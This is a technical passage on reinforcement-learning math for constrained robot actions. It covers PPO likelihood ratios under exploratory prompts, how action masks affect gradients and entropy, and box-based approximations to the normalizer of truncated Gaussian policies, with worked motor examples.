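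### Two prompts in one ratio

When Prompt Driven Exploration collects a rollout under an exploratory prompt $p$, the ordinary PPO ratio would train the policy under $p$ and might not improve it under the normal prompt $p_g$. Jiang and colleagues therefore average the current log-likelihoods under both prompts,

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \tfrac12 \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, p_g) + \tfrac12 \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, p),$$

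and subtract the log-likelihood under the policy and prompt that produced the action. Exponentiating gives

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, p_g)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, p)}}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t, p)}.$$

The numerator is a geometric mean, which gives the two log-likelihood gradients equal weight. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would give more weight to the gradient for the prompt under which the action is already more likely. If the probabilities were 0.04 under the normal prompt and 0.16 under the exploratory one, the exploratory prompt's gradient would get four times the weight, and training would be slow to raise the normal-prompt probabilities that most need to increase.

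An ordinary PPO ratio is 1 before the first gradient step, because the new and old policies are identical. Here it is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.16}/0.16 = 0.5$. PPO maximises the smaller of $w_t A_t$ and the same product with $w_t$ clipped to a range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If the action's advantage is positive, the smaller term is $0.5A_t$, so the update starts at half its usual strength. It can also continue for longer, because the ratio can grow by a factor of 2.4 before it reaches the upper threshold, instead of the usual 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the smaller term is the clipped one, $0.8A_t$, which is constant, so the action contributes no gradient.

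When the normal prompt favours the action, the pattern reverses.

| Probability: normal, exploratory | Starting ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.16 | 0.5 | Half strength | No update |
| 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | Full strength | Full strength |
| 0.16, 0.04 | 2 | No update | Double strength |

At the start of each update, PPO therefore reinforces successful actions that the exploratory prompt made more likely, but doesn't discourage unsuccessful ones. This may suit a method meant to find rare successes. It is a drawback if the developer subtracts a penalty for violating a constraint, because the penalty would at first not discourage the actions whose likelihood the exploratory prompt raised most.

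$w_t$ is not strictly a likelihood ratio, because the geometric mean of two different distributions sums to less than 1. If one prompt makes the robot choose a door over a mug 90% of the time and the other only 10%, the geometric mean is 0.3 for each object, which gives a total of 0.6. The starting ratio then averages 0.6 over the sampled actions. For actions with many components, the differences in log-likelihood add up, which can push individual ratios much further from 1. The distortion fades during training because PDE uses the normal prompt more often as it improves. When $p = p_g$, the formula becomes the ordinary ratio.

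### Maps whose determinant cancels

The ray mask turns a raw sample $u$ into exactly one feasible action $a = g(s,u)$, so the change-of-variables formula applies again:

$$\pi^{g}_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid s)}{\left|\det \partial g/\partial u\right|}.$$

Stolz and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper on masks that the determinant drops out of the policy gradient. The determinant depends on the state and the action but not on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero, and it cancels in PPO's ratio. A developer can therefore store the raw sample and its likelihood, and treat the mask as part of the environment.

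For entropy, the determinant matters:

$$\mathcal{H}(a) = \mathcal{H}(u) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left|\det \partial g/\partial u\right|\right].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes where the samples fall, and so changes the average, even though the determinant at each point stays the same. In the example of two motors with a shared power supply, the mask shrinks distances in each direction by some factor $k$, so the determinant is $k^2$. At (0.8, 0.4), $k$ is 2/3, so areas shrink to 4/9 and the density rises by a factor of 2.25. A narrow distribution of commands to one motor keeps its entropy because $k$ is 1 there, but the same distribution centred on equal commands loses $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ because $k$ is 1/2.

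Counting the entropy of executed actions thus rewards an SAC agent for using the motors unequally, even if the task does not. It also rewards the agent for visiting states with large feasible sets. If the range of allowed commands is 20 times narrower near some limit, the entropy there is lower by $\log 20 \approx 3$, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the entropy bonus falls by 0.6 at every step. Keeping away from limits may be useful, but a robot that has to work close to one would do better with the entropy of the raw sample, which is also easier to compute.

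For the generator mask, $a = c + G\beta$, Stolz and colleagues use the fact that a linear map of a normal distribution is normal. If $\beta$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the action has mean $c + G\mu$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^\top$, and the score for $\mu$ is

$$G^\top (G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(a - c - G\mu).$$

When $G$ is square and invertible, this equals the score of the raw output, so the mask again makes no difference. When $G$ has more columns than the action has components, the formula removes the noise caused by aliasing. For example, if $a = 0.5\beta_1 + 0.5\beta_2$, the outputs (0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) both produce the action 0.4. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, their raw scores are (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), whereas the formula gives (2.5, 2.5) for both. But the formula assumes that $\beta$ is unbounded, while the feasibility guarantee requires $\beta$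 to stay between −1 and 1, so it is accurate only if the implementation rarely clips $\beta$.

Projection has no density formula of this kind because it maps many samples to the same point. If the motor's commands have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, clipping sets 31% of them to exactly 1.0. The algorithm should store the raw sample, whose score is correct on average. Treating a clipped command of 1.0 as a normal draw would give a score of 1.25, but the raw commands above 1.0 have an average score of 2.85.

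### The normalizer of a truncated distribution

Truncation scales up the allowed part of the distribution by a factor of $1/Z(\theta)$, where

$$Z(\theta) = \int_{\mathcal{F}(s)} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,da$$

is the probability that an untruncated draw would be allowed. Inside the feasible set, the log-likelihood is $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log Z(\theta)$. Unlike the ray mask's determinant, $Z$ depends on $\theta$, so it remains in the gradient and in PPO's ratio.

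Suppose the motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, and the Gaussian policy has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4 before truncation. The normalizer is $Z = \Phi(0.5) - \Phi(-4.5) = 0.69$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At an action of 0.9, the untruncated score for the mean is $0.1/0.16 = 0.63$. Raising the mean also pushes more of the distribution past the upper limit, which lowers $Z$ and so increases the factor $1/Z$ that scales the density within the limits. This adds 1.27 to the score, so the correct value is 1.90.

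The correct score is $(a-m)/\sigma^2$, where $m$ is the mean of the truncated distribution from which the executed actions are drawn, here 0.60. The untruncated score subtracts 0.8 instead of $m$. At an action of 0.7, the untruncated score is −0.63 and the correct score is +0.65, so the algorithm would lower the mean after a good action when it should raise it. This sign error affects every action between 0.60 and 0.80, or 28% of actions.

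PPO's ratio is wrong in the same way. If the mean moves from 0.8 to 0.85, the likelihood of 0.9 rises by 10%, but the untruncated formula gives a rise of 2%. The policy could then change more than PPO's threshold is meant to allow.

The entropy of the truncated distribution is

$$\mathcal{H} = \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) + \log Z - \frac{u'\varphi(u') - l'\varphi(l')}{2Z},$$

where $l'$ and $u'$ are the distances from the mean to the lower and upper limits in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For the motor this is 0.01, compared with 0.50 without truncation. Using the untruncated value would also let an agent collect an ever larger entropy bonus by widening its distribution. The true entropy can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the value for a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

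### Approximating the normalizer

In their 2024 experiments, Stolz and colleagues treated $Z$ as a constant because they had no practical way to differentiate it for complicated sets. They suggested that this might explain why truncation converged slightly worse than the other masks. In November 2025, Stolz and colleagues published better estimates and tested how much the improvements matter.

If the feasible set is a box and the action's components are independent, the calculation is exact. The normalizer is the product of the components' normalizers and the entropy is the sum of their entropies. For other convex sets, the paper replaces the set with a box when computing $Z$ and the entropy, while still drawing actions from the true set. The outer box is the smallest one that contains the set. The inner box is the one inside the set with the largest geometric mean of its side lengths. In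 $d$ dimensions, the combined estimate is

$$Z \approx \left(1-\frac{1}{2^d}\right)Z_{\text{inner}} + \frac{1}{2^d}\,Z_{\text{outer}}.$$

The true $Z$ must lie between the values for the inner and outer boxes. In higher dimensions, the inner box gets more weight because a convex set tends to fill less of its outer box.

In the shared power supply example, the feasible set is a diamond, the outer box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, and the inner box runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The table applies each estimate to a policy with mean (0.8, 0.4) and a standard deviation of 0.4 for both commands. The last two columns show how much the normalizer adds to each command's score.

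| Estimate | $Z$ | Added for motor 1 | Added for motor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.31 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
| Inner box | 0.13 | 3.31 | 1.51 |
| Outer box | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 0.26 | 2.05 | 0.79 |
| Treated as constant | – | 0 | 0 |

All three estimates give a correction in the right direction, but the outer box corrects too little and the inner box too much. In a test on 1,000 random sets for each dimension from two to six, the combined estimate of $Z$ had the lowest median error in every dimension. The outer box had the highest error in dimensions three to six.

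The accuracy of $Z$ did not predict which estimate gave the best training results. Stolz and colleagues trained PPO and SAC ten times per setting on three simulated tasks: reaching a goal among obstacles in two dimensions, doing the same in three dimensions, and stabilising a four-rotor drone. On the two-dimensional goal task, both algorithms did best with the outer box, followed by the inner and combined estimates. Training with the exact formulas for box-shaped sets also gave high returns. The outer box's lead was much larger on the three-dimensional goal task.

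PPO and SAC both failed or struggled on the goal tasks when they used the untruncated likelihood and entropy. In the drone experiments with box-shaped sets, the exact formulas did best under PPO and were among the best under SAC. With the untruncated formulas, PPO failed after some initial progress and SAC learned nothing. But with more general sets, PPO did slightly better with the untruncated formulas than with any of the estimates. The comparison on box-shaped sets is the clearest evidence that the normalizer matters, because the correction there is exact.

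The paper attributes the outer box's success to numerical stability. When the policy's mean lies far outside a small feasible set, $Z$ is tiny and its logarithm is unreliable. If the mean in the diamond example were (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.05, the inner box's $Z$ would be about $6 \times 10^{-47}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The outer box would give 0.25, which is far too large because the true value is also tiny, but training can continue. With only three tasks, it is hard to tell how often such a bias will help.

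The estimates add little computation for boxes. For a set with flat faces, each outer box requires solving $2d$ linear programs, and each inner box requires a slightly harder optimization. This is in addition to the time needed to calculate the feasible set.

For sets that are non-convex or in several pieces, Stolz and colleagues propose covering the set with boxes that don't overlap. If $Z_i$ is the probability of box $i$ under the untruncated policy, then $Z$ is the sum of the $Z_i$, and each box has the weight $w_i = Z_i/Z$. The entropy is

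$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i + \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{H}_i.$$

Suppose the motor must also avoid commands between 0.2 and 0.5, where it vibrates. The allowed range below 0.2 then has a weight of 13%, and the one above 0.5 has a weight of 87%. The algorithm can draw an action by choosing a range with these probabilities and sampling inside it. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper leaves testing this approach in training to future work.

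### Sampling and differentiating at once

The 2025 paper also speeds up sampling. The algorithm first redraws from the untruncated distribution up to 100 times, and switches to the slower random walk inside the feasible set only if every draw falls outside it. In tests, this eliminated the very long waits that unlimited redrawing sometimes caused, and was usually much faster than the random walk alone. Sampling is still slow when the policy keeps most of its probability outside the feasible set.

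SAC must also differentiate through the sample. For a box, each component of the action can be written as

$$a = F^{-1}\big(F(l) + y\,(F(u)-F(l))\big),$$

where $y$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $F$ is the untruncated cumulative distribution, and $l$ and $u$ are the limits. The distribution of $y$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the derivative is exact.

For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues write the action as $a = \mu + L\tilde\varepsilon$, where $LL^\top$ is the covariance and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise truncated to a shifted and rescaled copy of the feasible set. They prove that the resulting samples have the right distribution. But the copy moves whenever $\mu$ changes, so the distribution of $\tilde\varepsilon$ depends on $\theta$, and a derivative that holds $\tilde\varepsilon$ fixed is only approximate. In the motor example, this derivative implies that raising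 $\mu$ by 0.01 raises every action by 0.01, but the average action rises by only about 0.005 because of the limit. SAC's good results with these sets suggest that the error is tolerable, but the exact formula is better for a box.

### Checking the likelihoods during training

An easy test in an ordinary PPO run is to check that every likelihood ratio is 1 on freshly collected data, before any gradient step. PDE and C3PO depart from this by design. In any other method, a ratio other than 1 means that the stored and recomputed likelihoods come from different distributions, perhaps because only one includes the normalizer.

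This test misses noise that both likelihoods leave out, such as the external noise that *SA-VLA* warns about. For a Gaussian policy, logging $(u-\mu)/\sigma$ can reveal such noise, where $u$ is the raw sample including any external noise. These values should have mean 0 and variance 1. Independent external noise as large as the policy's own doubles the variance, and an offset of one standard deviation held for a whole rollout shifts that rollout's mean to 1.

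For a truncated policy, the share of untruncated draws that fall inside the feasible set estimates $Z$ directly. In the motor example it should be about 69%. If the formula and this estimate differ by much more than sampling error, either the approximation is poor for that state or the code is using the wrong set.
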